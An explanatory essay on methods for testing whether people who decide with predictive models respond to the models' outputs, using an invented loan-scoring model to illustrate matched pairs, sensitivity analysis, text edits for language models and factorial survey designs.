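# Testing with hypothetical cases whether people who decide with a model respond to its inputs

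## What the test asks

Predictive models now advise people who decide about bail, loans, diagnoses, hiring and college admissions. Usually the model supplies a score or a recommendation and a trained person makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes the hope that this person will absorb the model's imperfections instead of passing them on. Whether that happens depends on how the person's decisions respond to the model. A tester can examine this by giving the person invented cases that differ in a single fact, then recording whether the model's output changes, whether the person's decision changes, and whether the change in output caused the change in decision.

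### One applicant, seen twice

A loan officer opens a file. The applicant missed one payment in the last year, owes debts equal to 30% of income and has spent three years in the current job. A risk score of 32 stands at the top of the page. Some files later the officer meets the same applicant again, except that the applicant has now missed three payments and the score is 44. Does the officer decide differently? (The officer, the applicant and the model are inventions, and all worked calculations below use them.)

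The model's inputs are the facts it receives, and its output is the score it computes from them. The decision is the answer the tester records from the officer. Here the answer is approve or refuse, but a tester could also ask for an interest rate or a rating from 0 to 100. Each file is a scenario, an invented or edited case that a participant sees with or without a model's output. A factor is a fact that the tester varies between scenarios, and its levels are the values it takes, so missed payments is a factor with the levels one and three. The base case is the scenario the tester starts from when making changes. A single-factor change alters one fact and holds all the others fixed, and two scenarios that differ only by such a change form a matched pair.

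A factor does not have to be an input to the model. For example, the tester could vary a letter explaining the applicant's missed payments that the officer reads but the model never receives. The tester can also print any score on any file, so the term "displayed output" covers whatever score, prediction or recommendation the officer sees, whether or not the model would produce it.

The invented model computes its score as

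score = 20 + 6p + 0.4d − 2y, plus a further 5p when d is above 40,

where p is the number of missed payments in the last year, d is debt as a percentage of income and y is years in the current job. A higher score means a higher predicted risk of default; the points are not percentages. The base case has p = 1, d = 30 and y = 3, which gives 20 + 6 + 12 − 6 = 32. With p = 3 and the rest unchanged, the score is 20 + 18 + 12 − 6 = 44. The extra term makes a missed payment cost 6 points for an applicant with modest debts and 11 for an applicant who owes more than 40% of income. Statisticians call such a dependence of one factor's effect on the level of another an interaction.

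### Three links

The two additional missed payments can reach the officer's decision through the score or through the officer's own reading of the file. That makes three links to test:

- **From fact to output.** The model's score may or may not move when the fact changes. The size of the movement is the model response, 12 points in this pair.
- **From output to decision.** The officer may or may not decide differently because the score is 44 and not 32. The effect through the model is the change in the decision that the change in displayed output causes while the facts of the case stay fixed.
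- **From fact to decision.** The officer can see the missed payments and may dislike them whatever the score. This is the direct effect, the part that remains when the displayed output stays fixed.

The matched pair measures the total response, which is the change in the decision when the fact changes and the displayed output changes with it.

Theoretical papers on algorithmic advice describe the decision in the same way, but they differ on what the person responds to besides the recommendation. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), the algorithm's information determines a recommendation, and the person responds to that recommendation and to their own private information. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) instead treats the person as a function of the recommendation and the observable features of the case. A real loan officer fits both descriptions,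 because they have read the file and may also have met the applicant. The officer's answers to a matched pair that differs in missed payments are hard to interpret because missed payments are both in the file the officer reads and among the model's inputs.

### Why the answer alone settles little

Four invented officers, each with a simple rule, show the difficulty.

| Officer's rule | One missed payment, score 32 | Three missed payments, score 44 | Does the officer use the score? |
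|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses at a score of 40 or more | Approves | Refuses | Yes |
| Refuses at two or more missed payments | Approves | Refuses | No |
| Refuses at a score of 50 or more | Approves | Approves | Yes |
| Refuses when debts exceed 40% of income | Approves | Approves | No |

Two officers can leave their decisions unchanged for different reasons. The officer with a cutoff of 50 follows the score and approves both times because the 12-point increase leaves the score below the cutoff. Five missed payments would bring the score to 56, and this officer would then refuse. The officer who looks only at debts would still approve. A tester cannot tell the two officers apart from the pair alone, because both approve each time.

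The model may also be the problem. If the bank had bought a model that ignores missed payments, both files would have had a score of 32, and the officer would have had no difference in scores to respond to. Displaying scores in coarse bands causes a milder version of this problem. The university that Lee and colleagues studied showed its admissions officers a number from 1 to 10, so they could not see a change in an applicant's predicted chances if it stayed within one band.

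If the decision doesn't change, the officer's own view of missed payments must have had too little effect, and the route through the model must have failed at some step or had too little effect as well. The exception is when both routes work but push the decision in opposite directions. Something close to this happened in Virginia, where Stevenson and Doleac studied risk scores in felony sentencing. According to Lee and colleagues' account of that study, higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. A test that varied only the defendant's age might have found little change in the sentence and missed both effects.

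A small average effect can hide opposite effects in different groups. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that giving a judge a pretrial risk score had little overall impact on the judge's decisions, but also reports tentative signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and harsher for men it classed as risky.

A changed decision is just as hard to interpret. An officer who refuses at a score of 40 and an officer who refuses at two missed payments give identical answers to the pair, though only the first has looked at the score. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define a person's level of reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation given that it differs from what the person would have recommended alone. They leave reliance undefined where the two agree.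 Missed payments both worry the officer and raise the score, so a matched pair like this tends to produce agreement, and nobody can infer reliance from that.

The admissions experiment shows that admission rates can rise with a model's score even when showing a higher score has no detectable effect on decisions. Lee and colleagues worked with a selective American university during its 2022 admissions cycle and built two models of similar accuracy from slightly different historical data. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants, and a random draw determined which model's score the admissions officers saw for each application. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 0.33, which is statistically indistinguishable from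 zero. Admission rates still rose steadily with the displayed score, probably because strong applications earn high scores and also impress the people who read them. An observer who saw only that pattern would have concluded that officers follow the model.

Lee and colleagues estimated algorithmic sensitivity, the average effect on decisions of showing a more favourable instead of a less favourable output for the same case. They detected no effect, but their estimate is imprecise enough to allow one of around one percentage point, which would be a sizeable fraction of the roughly 4% admission rate among applicants in the comparison. The university also offered the scores as a rough guide to which files deserved early attention, with no cutoff, so the result could be quite different at a bank that expects its officers to act on a score.

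The comparable step for the loan officer would be to print a score of 44 on the file with one missed payment. An officer who uses a cutoff of 40 would now refuse the loan, while one who counts missed payments would still approve it.

### Response is not correctness

The test doesn't require knowing whether the applicant would repay. Even if the invented model weighed missed payments absurdly, an officer who followed it would show a strong effect through the model. A stronger response also isn't necessarily better. An officer who marks the applicant down for three missed payments, and again for a score that already includes them, may be counting one fact twice.

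Lee and colleagues see it as an advantage that their definition assumes neither a correct decision nor an accurate prediction. This suits college admissions, where a university weighs several aims against each other and no agreed right answer exists. Much other research does judge whether people respond correctly to recommendations. Under one common definition, reliance is appropriate when the person accepts correct recommendations and rejects incorrect ones. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) uses bank loans to illustrate a problem with this definition. Suppose two applications are identical and the AI gives both the same recommendation, that default is unlikely. One borrower may still default and the other repay, so an officer who sensibly treats the two alike is judged right in one case and wrong in the other. The paper considers an alternative definition, under which reliance is appropriate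 when the person accepts a recommendation that the AI could be *expected* to get right more often than the person would.

A test with hypothetical cases shows how people respond to a model's outputs. It can't show whether the model is accurate or the decisions are good, because that requires evidence about outcomes, and invented loan applicants never repay or default. The exception is when a tester includes a deliberately wrong output to see whether anyone notices the error.

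### Where the method comes from

Psychologists worked with a version of the same limit in the 1950s. Egon Brunswik, who mostly studied perception, held that people judge what they cannot observe directly from several visible cues, all of them fallible and many of them correlated. His diagram, which places the cues between the judge and the thing judged, became known as the lens model. His student Kenneth Hammond applied it to clinical judgment in 1955. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe the two studies he drew on. In one, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from Rorschach inkblot tests. Hammond fitted an equation to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients and used it to predict that clinician's judgments of the other 39; the median correlation was 0.85. Because the patients had also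 taken an IQ test, he could see that some clinicians relied on invalid cues and others neglected valid ones. In the other study, clinicians predicted how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia. Hammond had no objective outcome to compare these predictions with, so he could only compare how different clinicians used the cues.

The second design became the more common one. Dhami and Ayton used it in a postal study of 81 British judges, who each made bail decisions on 41 hypothetical cases. The cases varied in nine cues, such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's ties to the community. Seven of the cases were repeats, to show how consistently each judge decided. Studies of this type typically find that about three cues account for a person's judgments. Hammond's group also developed an equation that breaks the accuracy of a person's judgments into components. *Whose Alignment?*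 (2026) applies the lens model to examine whether organisations and language models weight the same cues alike.

The bail judges in that postal survey had no risk score, so researchers could study only the direct link from fact to decision. A score adds an unusual cue, because the model computes it from the other cues. Matched pairs also conflict with Brunswik's own rule that researchers should sample cases from the population to which they mean to generalise, since changing one fact in a file may describe an applicant of a kind the bank rarely sees.

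The use of invented cases in sociology has a separate origin. Paul Lazarsfeld suggested that his student Peter Rossi describe fictitious families, systematically varying their occupation, education, ethnicity and place of residence, and ask people to judge the families' social standing. According to Reineck, Lilienthal and colleagues, in *Das faktorielle Survey*, Rossi's 1951 dissertation attracted little notice, and he revived the method only in the 1970s, probably because the analysis required so much computation. Sociologists call the method the factorial survey, and their "vignettes" and "dimensions" are the scenarios and factors of the loan example. Jasso (2020), in *Factorial survey*, says it aims to recover the "equations-inside-the-head" by which people turn the features of a case into a judgment. Treischl and Wolbring (2022), in *The Past, Present and Future of Factorial Survey Experiments*,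 found only a few published applications a year until 2006 and a marked rise afterwards. They count the link between hypothetical answers and actual behaviour among the unresolved problems.

The remaining ancestor, sensitivity analysis, concerns the model alone and studies how much of the uncertainty in its output comes from each input. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) traces it partly to the experimental designs that the statistician Ronald Fisher formalised in the 1920s and 1930s. Factorial experiments, in which researchers vary several factors together, spread widely in the 1950s, and Rossi's survey borrowed from them too. Once computers were powerful enough, modellers could run the same kind of experiment on a program. Yet Tarantola and colleagues complain that practitioners in almost every discipline still mostly explore a model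 locally, often by changing one input at a time, and so overlook interactions. The invented loan model has such an interaction. A tester who changed only missed payments from the base case would measure an effect of 6 points per missed payment, and would not learn that the effect is 11 points for applicants with heavier debts.

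## Finding out how the model itself responds

Before any officer sees a file, the tester runs the edited cases through the model alone and notes which facts change the score, by how much and for which applicants. Nobody can fault an officer for ignoring a change that the model ignores too. The tester should record the score in the form the officer will see, since rounding or coarse bands can hide a change.

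### Stepping one input at a time

The simplest procedure is one-factor-at-a-time analysis. The tester runs the model on a base case, changes one input, runs the model again and records the difference, then restores that input before changing the next. For the invented applicant in the base case, raising missed payments from one to three adds 12 points. Raising debts from 30% to 50% of income adds 13 points, 8 from the debts themselves and 5 from the extra points the formula adds above 40%. Five more years in the job reduce the score by 10 points.

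Testing only two values of an input can hide the shape of the model's response. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, make this criticism of tornado diagrams, the bar charts that many analysts use to show the output at one low and one high value of each input. A tester who tries only debts of 30% and 50% could take the 13-point difference between them for a steady slope of 0.65 points per percentage point. Running the model at every value in between gives a response curve with a slope of 0.4 and a jump of 5 points just above 40%. The jump matters for choosing matched pairs because applicants with debts of 39% and 41% differ by 5.8 points, while applicants with debts of 30% and 32% differ by 0.8, which an officer could reasonably disregard.

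That curve belongs to one applicant. For someone with three missed payments the jump at 40% is 15 points, and for someone with none there is no jump at all. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, therefore propose drawing a separate curve for every case in the data. The older partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, shows only the average of those curves. Its height at a value v of the chosen input is

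average(v) = (1/N) × Σ f(v, other inputs of case i),

where f is the model and the sum runs over the N cases. In other words, the analyst gives every case the value v, leaves its other inputs alone and averages the outputs.

The average can be badly misleading. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which each one-unit increase in one input raised the outcome by 5 when another input was zero or more, and lowered it by 5 otherwise. They fitted a standard machine-learning model to the data and drew both plots. The average curve was nearly flat, as if the input hardly mattered, while the individual curves rose or fell steeply. They found a milder case in real data on Boston house prices. The average curve for the age of the homes was almost level, but the predicted price tended to rise with age in districts where homes had many rooms and fall where they had few.

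If an input does not interact with the others, its curves differ only in height. In the invented loan model, the curves for years in the job all fall 2 points a year, while those for missed payments climb either 6 or 11 points per missed payment. If half of the bank's applicants owed more than 40% of their income, the average curve would climb 8.5 points per missed payment, a slope that no applicant's own curve has.

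### What single changes miss

The interaction shows up as soon as the tester changes missed payments and debts together. The invented model gives these scores to an applicant with three years in the job:

| | Debts 30% | Debts 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One missed payment | 32 | 45 |
| Three missed payments | 44 | 67 |

The single changes add 12 and 13 points, so a tester who summed them would expect the applicant in the bottom right corner to score 57. The model gives 67, because both changes together add 35. The missing 10 points are the extra points the model adds for the two additional missed payments. If an officer refuses applicants who score 60 or more, a tester who expected 57 would attribute the refusal to the officer's personal dislike of the applicant's record, when the officer had followed the score.

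An obvious fix is to vary the inputs in pairs, running every value of one against every value of the other. Kozlova and Yeomans note that this catches interactions between two inputs but soon takes a lot of work. Ten inputs make 45 pairs, and the method would still miss an effect that needs three inputs to change together. They reviewed 131 papers on real options, a method for valuing the flexibility in an investment project, and found that 66% changed one input at a time, 22% changed two, and only four papers used methods that vary all the inputs together. Their search picked up only papers that mention sensitivity analysis in the title, abstract or keywords, so testing in the field as a whole is probably less thorough.

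Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni offered a geometric argument against single changes in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), and Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, restate it. Rescale every input so that it runs from 0 to 1. With three inputs, all possible cases then fill a cube with sides of length 1. Put the base case at the centre. Moving one input as far as it will go takes the tester half a unit, to the middle of a face and never to a corner. Every case the tester can reach this way therefore lies within a sphere of radius ½ that just touches the faces. With k inputs the sphere has the volume

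V(k) = π^(k/2) / Γ(k/2 + 1) × (1/2)^k,

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. The cube always has a volume of 1, so V(k) is also the share of it that the sphere fills. For three inputs the share is π/6, about 52%. For ten it is about 0.25%. Even these figures are generous to the method, because single changes reach only the lines that run through the centre parallel to the edges, and most of the sphere stays unvisited too.

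Saltelli (2016) compares the result to total blindness about what a model does when all its inputs can vary. That seems too strong to me as a general verdict, because volume in the cube of inputs doesn't measure how the model behaves.

If the effects of the inputs add up, changing one input at a time over its full range recovers the whole model, however small the sphere. But changing one input at a time from a single base case cannot show whether the effects add up.

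Modellers still have reasons to change one input at a time. According to Saltelli and colleagues, modellers trust the base case and dislike moving far from it, and a model is more likely to crash when many inputs change at once. Single changes are also easy to interpret, because any change in the output must come from the one input that changed. The last reason also applies to experiments with people, which is why matched pairs are useful despite their limits.

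### Moving from many starting points, or moving everything

In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a method that keeps single changes but makes them from many randomly chosen starting points. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, give the formulas. From starting point i, the elementary effect of an input is

Dᵢ = [f(case i with the input moved by Δ) − f(case i)] / Δ,

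and r starting points yield three summaries:

- mean: μ = (1/r) Σ Dᵢ
- mean of absolute values: μ* = (1/r) Σ |Dᵢ|
- spread: σ = √[(1/r) Σ (Dᵢ − μ)²]

The mean alone, like an average curve, can hide effects that cancel out. In the simulated example with slopes of 5 and −5, μ would be close to zero while μ* would be close to 5. A large spread means that the effect depends on the starting point, either because the input interacts with another or because its own curve bends or jumps. The method does not distinguish between these two causes.

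The method takes r(k + 1) runs for k inputs, where r is the number of starting points, usually between 4 and 10. Iooss and Lemaître tried it on a simple flood model with eight inputs, such as the flow of the river and the height of the dyke. With five starting points and 45 runs, they identified three inputs with no visible influence and fixed them at typical values. The spreads were small compared with the mean effects for the height of the overflow, so the model was close to additive for that output. The spreads and mean effects were similar in size for the cost of flooding and of the dyke.

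Variance-based indices, which many authors call Sobol' indices after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', require all the inputs to vary together. They divide the variance of the output Y among the inputs. The first-order index of input Xⱼ is

Sⱼ = Var(E[Y | Xⱼ]) / Var(Y),

where E[Y | Xⱼ] is the average output at a given value of Xⱼ. It is the share of the variance that the input accounts for on its own. The total index Tⱼ adds the shares of every interaction in which the input takes part, so a gap between Tⱼ and Sⱼ reveals interactions.

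The invented loan model is small enough to work out both sets of measures exactly. Let each input take two equally likely values, independently of the others, and count the step from the lower to the higher value as one unit:

| Input | μ | μ* | σ | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments (1 or 3) | 17 | 17 | 5 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Debts (30% or 50%) | 18 | 18 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
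| Years in job (3 or 8) | −10 | 10 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Missed payments and debts have a spread of 5 because the effect of each depends on the other. Their interaction accounts for only about 3% of the variance in the score, but it adds 10 points for the applicant with three missed payments and high debts, enough to put that applicant past a cutoff of 60. A tester who plans to use particular pairs should therefore look up the scores for those pairs rather than rely on a low index.

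Eight runs cover every combination here, but larger models need sampling. Iooss and Lemaître report that estimating the index of a single input to within 10% can take 10,000 runs, though more evenly spread samples sometimes cut this by a factor of ten. A common design obtains the first-order and total indices of all k inputs from N(k + 2) runs, where N is often in the hundreds or thousands. That many runs are quick with a scoring formula but take a long time with a slow simulation. It is sensible to screen the inputs with elementary effects first, drop those that have no effect and calculate indices for the rest.

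### Applicants who do not exist

The standard versions of these methods treat the inputs as independent, so they allow any combination of values, but real inputs tend to be correlated. Few people who owe nothing will have missed three payments in the last year, yet the invented formula gives such a person a score of 32 after three years in the job, the same as the base applicant. A bank's data on past loans would include few such people, or none. A model trained on that data would still produce a score for them, but the score would depend on how the algorithm happened to extrapolate from quite different applicants.

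*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) identifies extrapolation as a serious flaw in partial dependence plots, which assign every value of an input to every case. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) extends the criticism to methods that shuffle one input among the cases and measure how much accuracy falls. In earlier simulations, such methods had overstated the importance of correlated inputs, and the paper attributes this to extrapolation.

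Averaging the predictions for people who actually have a given value avoids impossible cases but mixes in the effects of related inputs. If applicants with missed payments also tend to have heavy debts, the curve for missed payments includes part of the effect of the debts. Apley's alternative, the accumulated local effects plot, divides the input's range into short intervals. For the cases in each interval, it changes the input from one end of the interval to the other and averages the changes in the prediction. Adding up these averages gives the curve. No case moves far from its real values, and its other inputs stay fixed.

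No method removes the ambiguity entirely. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that when inputs are highly correlated, measures of importance often differ drastically depending on whether they vary an input independently of the others or preserve its correlation with them. A tester who says that a model "uses" missed payments should therefore say which kind of variation the claim is based on.

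Correlation between inputs also weakens the geometric argument, since many corners of the cube may contain nobody and a tester loses little by leaving them out. But testing only single changes is still not enough. If heavy debts and missed payments go together, many people are in the corner where both are high, which is where the invented model has its interaction.

Interactive what-if tools let a tester explore such cases by hand. *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016) describes one called Prospector and demonstrates it on predictions of disease from health records. The user makes up a patient by dragging a slider for each input, and the predicted risk updates at once. The tool greys out values known to be impossible, and a slider dragged onto one snaps back to the last possible value. Prospector can also rank the inputs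 by how much changing them would alter the prediction.

Prospector's curves exposed a fault in one model. Predicted risk should have risen with blood glucose, but it dipped sharply at the average value. Many patients had no glucose measurement, and the developers had filled the gaps with the average, so the model had learned to associate that value with untested patients. A tester who chose average glucose for the base case would have measured a response to missing data. Tools like Prospector are good for finding such oddities, but a user who moves sliders by hand will try only a few combinations, so the tester needs a systematic search before claiming that the model does not respond to an input.

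### Changes that would bring others with them

A combination of inputs can be plausible and still misrepresent what would happen if the applicant's circumstances changed. Suppose an invented applicant with one missed payment, debts of 50% of income and three years in the job moves to a job that pays 25% more, which reduces debts to 40% of income. Changing that input alone lowers the score from 45 to 36. But the move also resets years in the current job to zero, which adds 6 points, so the score would be 42.

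This problem is central to research on algorithmic recourse, which studies what people can do to get a better decision from a model. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) explains that a change to selected inputs corresponds to a real action only when it does not affect the other inputs or when the person somehow holds them fixed. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) observes that researchers often assume the inputs can change independently because this simplifies the calculation, and warns that the assumption can lead to wrong conclusions even when the causal relations among the inputs are simple.

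Assuming that inputs vary independently does less harm when studying the model itself. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) accepts that this assumption may suit an analysis of a classifier's behaviour, but objects to it for interventions in the world, where a higher income would probably raise a person's savings too. Measuring the model's response in a matched pair is an analysis of its behaviour. A fall in score from 45 to 36 correctly describes how the invented formula treats debts, but it would be poor advice to the applicant. Officers reading the file may well assume that other inputs change too, which is an issue to address when writing the cases.

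### When the model reads text

A bank could also give the whole file to a language model and ask for a recommendation. The tester then has to edit text instead of varying a short list of numbers. The edit should change only the chosen fact, but it must change that fact everywhere it appears. If the tester replaces "one missed payment" with "three missed payments" in the summary, they must also edit a letter further down in which the applicant apologises for a single lapse.

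*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) shows how to check such edits. The study tested whether automatic reviewers respond to edits that damage a research paper's reasoning. Human annotators examined 92 edited versions of 10 papers and judged whether each edit was plausible, was minimal and affected the paper's soundness. Because an automatic reviewer may react to any edit, the study also made neutral edits that should not have affected the assessment, and compared the responses to both kinds.

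Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same file can produce an approval on one run and a refusal on the next. The tester therefore has to run each version repeatedly and compare rates. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. One of their cases shows that wording with no bearing on the right answer can act as an input. Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function that returns random whole numbers. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", without changing what the function did, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

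Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as having a real effect if it moved the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and as having none if it moved the rate by 15 or less, and they discarded the cases in between. The wide gap is reasonable because, when a rate is near one half, the difference between two sets of 30 responses has a standard error of about 13 points, so a shift of 15 could easily be chance and a shift of 50 could not. They also filtered out edits that changed several things at once and behaviours that shifted with any small rewording, such as a change to the name of a character in a story. These rules suit a search for clear causes, but they would miss a bias that affected many loan applicants slightly.

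Repeated sampling deals with randomness but not with sensitivity to wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender as it was, the model changed 14.1% of its answers, a statistically indistinguishable rate. The 14.9% alone is therefore not evidence of a strong response to gender.

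Their remedy is to compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. The matching is necessary because longer rewordings cause more changes. In one test, the share of altered answers to a question about whether patients could manage at home rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrase grew from 5% to 60% of the text. For each case i the researchers calculate

Δᵢ = D(original, edited) − D(original, paraphrased),

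where D measures the distance between the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, and then test whether the average of Δᵢ is above zero. The probabilities carry more information than the answers. A fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 is a real response, though the answer stays the same.

Yang and colleagues used the comparison with paraphrases to re-examine an earlier study of 100 patient descriptions, which had reported that language models respond to gender and writing style when recommending care. They ran 120 tests across two Llama models, four kinds of edit, three questions and five measures. Only 5 were significant, all for the smaller model and edits that added expressive language. No gender edit had an effect significantly different from that of paraphrasing. A separate check showed that repeated sampling is not enough by itself. Of 24 combinations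 of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than the random variation between runs, but 12 of those effects were no larger than that of a paraphrase.

The comparison is strict, but it still detects some effects. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases. The method also detected a small bias when the model had to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in the larger of two Qwen models, although it rarely changed the answer.

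Equal rates of change do not prove equal effects, because a rate ignores direction. If paraphrases pushed answers both ways while a gender swap pushed them all the same way, the two rates could match and the model would still be biased. Yang and colleagues recommend regression when the tester expects a particular direction, as a loan tester would for missed payments. They acknowledge that a paraphrase can alter the meaning slightly, which makes a real effect harder to detect, and that their medical samples were small. A null result therefore means the tester could not distinguish the model's response to the fact from its response to wording, and the model may still respond to the fact.

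For the invented bank, the tester would need the original of each file, a version with the same facts in different words, and a version changed to show three missed payments. Suppose the language model recommended refusal in 6 of 30 runs for the original, 8 for the reworded file and 21 for the file with three missed payments. The 15 additional refusals would be hard to attribute to wording or chance. A difference of 3 would not justify any claim about missed payments. Before officers take part, the tester should also save the exact recommendations the officers will see. If the model ran afresh for each officer, two officers could receive opposite advice on the same file, and that alone might explain a difference between their decisions.

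## Writing the cases and assigning them to people

Once the tester has saved a score for every edited file, officers can take part. How much the tester can learn from their answers depends on which files they see, in which combinations and in what order.

### Facts, levels and base cases

A test of the loan officers should vary at least one fact the model responds to, such as missed payments. It should also vary a fact that officers read but the model never receives, such as the letter explaining those payments. Any effect of the letter must come from the officers' own reading. It also helps to vary a detail that should matter to nobody, such as the reference number on the file. If officers refuse more often when the number is odd, the difference is due to chance or to a mistake in the test, perhaps sending the odd-numbered files to a stricter branch.

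The levels have to be far enough apart for officers to see a difference in the output. If the bank displays scores in bands of ten points, applicants with one missed payment (a score of 32) and two (38) fall in the same band, while an applicant with three (44) falls in the next. But the levels should be ones that officers see at work. Nine missed payments would alarm any officer, so the tester would learn little about how officers judge ordinary files.

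Officers also fill gaps in a file. Someone who reads about three missed payments may suppose that the applicant has been ill or is about to lose the job, and then decide partly on a fact that the tester never wrote down. The usual remedy is to state the facts that readers are likely to infer and keep them the same in both versions. For *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 office workers whether they would seek a colleague's help after doing a task with or without AI. Before the scenarios began, they told participants that their colleagues were peers with similar experience, so that nobody would imagine a boss in one scenario and a trainee in another. For the loan officers, both files could give the applicant's income and health. The remedy has limits, because ruling out illness in a file draws attention to it.

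The choice of base case matters as much as the choice of fact. The invented officer with a cutoff of 50 approves the base applicant whether the applicant has missed one payment or three. If the applicant's debts are 50% of income, the two additional missed payments raise the score from 45 to 67, and the officer refuses. The officer's response to missed payments therefore shows in the decision only when the base case is borderline. Officers have different cutoffs, so the tester needs several base cases with different scores. The tester can find them by showing candidate cases to a few officers and keeping those that some approve and others refuse. Chow and colleagues likewise wrote their scenarios so that both asking for help and not asking would be plausible.

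A test that uses only borderline cases overstates how much the model matters in everyday work. If the model raises the refusal rate for borderline applications by 10 percentage points, but only one application in five is borderline and the rest are unaffected, the overall refusal rate rises by 2 percentage points. A tester who wants to estimate the effect on the whole workload needs to include clear cases too, in realistic proportions.

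### Pairs, factorials and random combinations

A matched pair shows the effect of changing one fact while the others stay fixed at one set of values. To learn whether the effect of missed payments depends on debts, the tester needs more combinations. A full factorial design includes every combination, so four factors with two levels each require 2⁴ = 16 files.

Participants don't each have to judge every case. In a factorial survey, the method Rossi introduced to sociology, each person usually judges a subset, or deck, and the analysis combines the decks. Chow and colleagues used 32 scenarios with AI, which combined one four-level factor with three two-level factors, and four scenarios without AI. Each participant judged eight of the scenarios with AI and two of those without. A schedule drawn up in advance spread the scenarios evenly across participants, so each scenario with AI received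 about 60 usable judgments.

The tester can also leave some files out altogether. Suppose the factors are missed payments, debts, years in the job and the explanatory letter. Code the lower level of each as −1 and the higher as +1, counting a letter as +1. Write all eight combinations of the first three factors, and add a letter only when the product of their codes is +1:

| File | Missed payments | Debts | Years in job | Letter | Score |
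|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 3 | No | 32 |
| 2 | 3 | 30% | 3 | Yes | 44 |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 3 | Yes | 45 |
| 4 | 3 | 50% | 3 | No | 67 |
| 5 | 1 | 30% | 8 | Yes | 22 |
| 6 | 3 | 30% | 8 | No | 34 |
| 7 | 1 | 50% | 8 | No | 35 |
| 8 | 3 | 50% | 8 | Yes | 57 |

This half fraction needs 8 files instead of 16. The effect of missed payments is the average refusal rate for files 2, 4, 6 and 8 minus the average for files 1, 3, 5 and 7. The two groups have the same mix of debts, years and letters, so none of these alone can account for the difference.

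The price is confounding, which means that two effects produce the same pattern in the data and no analysis can separate them. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives an extreme example. A chemist runs a reaction twice at 250° with 1% catalyst and twice at 200° with 1.5%, and cannot tell which change altered the yield. The half fraction above mixes effects less crudely. The effect of each single factor mixes only with the interaction of the other three, which is often small. But the interactions between two factors mix with each other in these pairs:

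- missed payments × debts with years in job × letter
- missed payments × years in job with debts × letter
- missed payments × letter with debts × years in job

Statisticians call such a design resolution IV, and NIST, the American standards institute, puts the eight-run design for four factors in that class. The confounding is awkward here because the invented loan model has an interaction between missed payments and debts. If officers follow the score, their refusals will rise most when both are high. In the half fraction, that pattern can't be distinguished from the one that would appear if a letter helped applicants less after eight years in the job than after three.

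The half fraction also contains no matched pairs, because any two of its files differ in at least two facts. It suits a tester who wants the average effects of several facts, but to see how one officer responds to one change, the tester needs either the other eight files as well or a set of matched pairs.

Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, used a half fraction of this kind. They showed each of 727 people one description of someone writing with AI and asked whether the writer should disclose the AI use. The fraction covered four facts about how the writer had used the AI, such as the writer's effort and how deliberately they had steered it. The study separately randomized whether each participant took the position of reader or writer, and combined both positions with all eight versions. This made it possible to compare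 the effect of steering between the two positions. Deliberate steering reduced the perceived need for disclosure among readers, by 1.24 in log-odds, but not among writers, for whom the estimate was slightly positive.

Fang and colleagues used a resolution IV design, which keeps the effects of single factors separate from two-factor interactions. They therefore seem mistaken in saying that their design may confound the two. They also seem mistaken in saying that this does no harm because they did not analyse the interactions. In a weaker design that did confound them, leaving the interactions out of the analysis would not remove them from the estimates of single-factor effects.

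With many factors, even a fraction of the combinations can be too many to handle, so testers often draw the levels at random for each file instead. Market researchers developed this approach, called conjoint analysis, and political scientists have adopted it. Participants typically see two profiles side by side and choose one, or rate each separately. Ten factors with two levels each make 1,024 combinations. Most of these may never appear, but the tester can still estimate the effect of missed payments by comparing all the files that show three with all those that show one.

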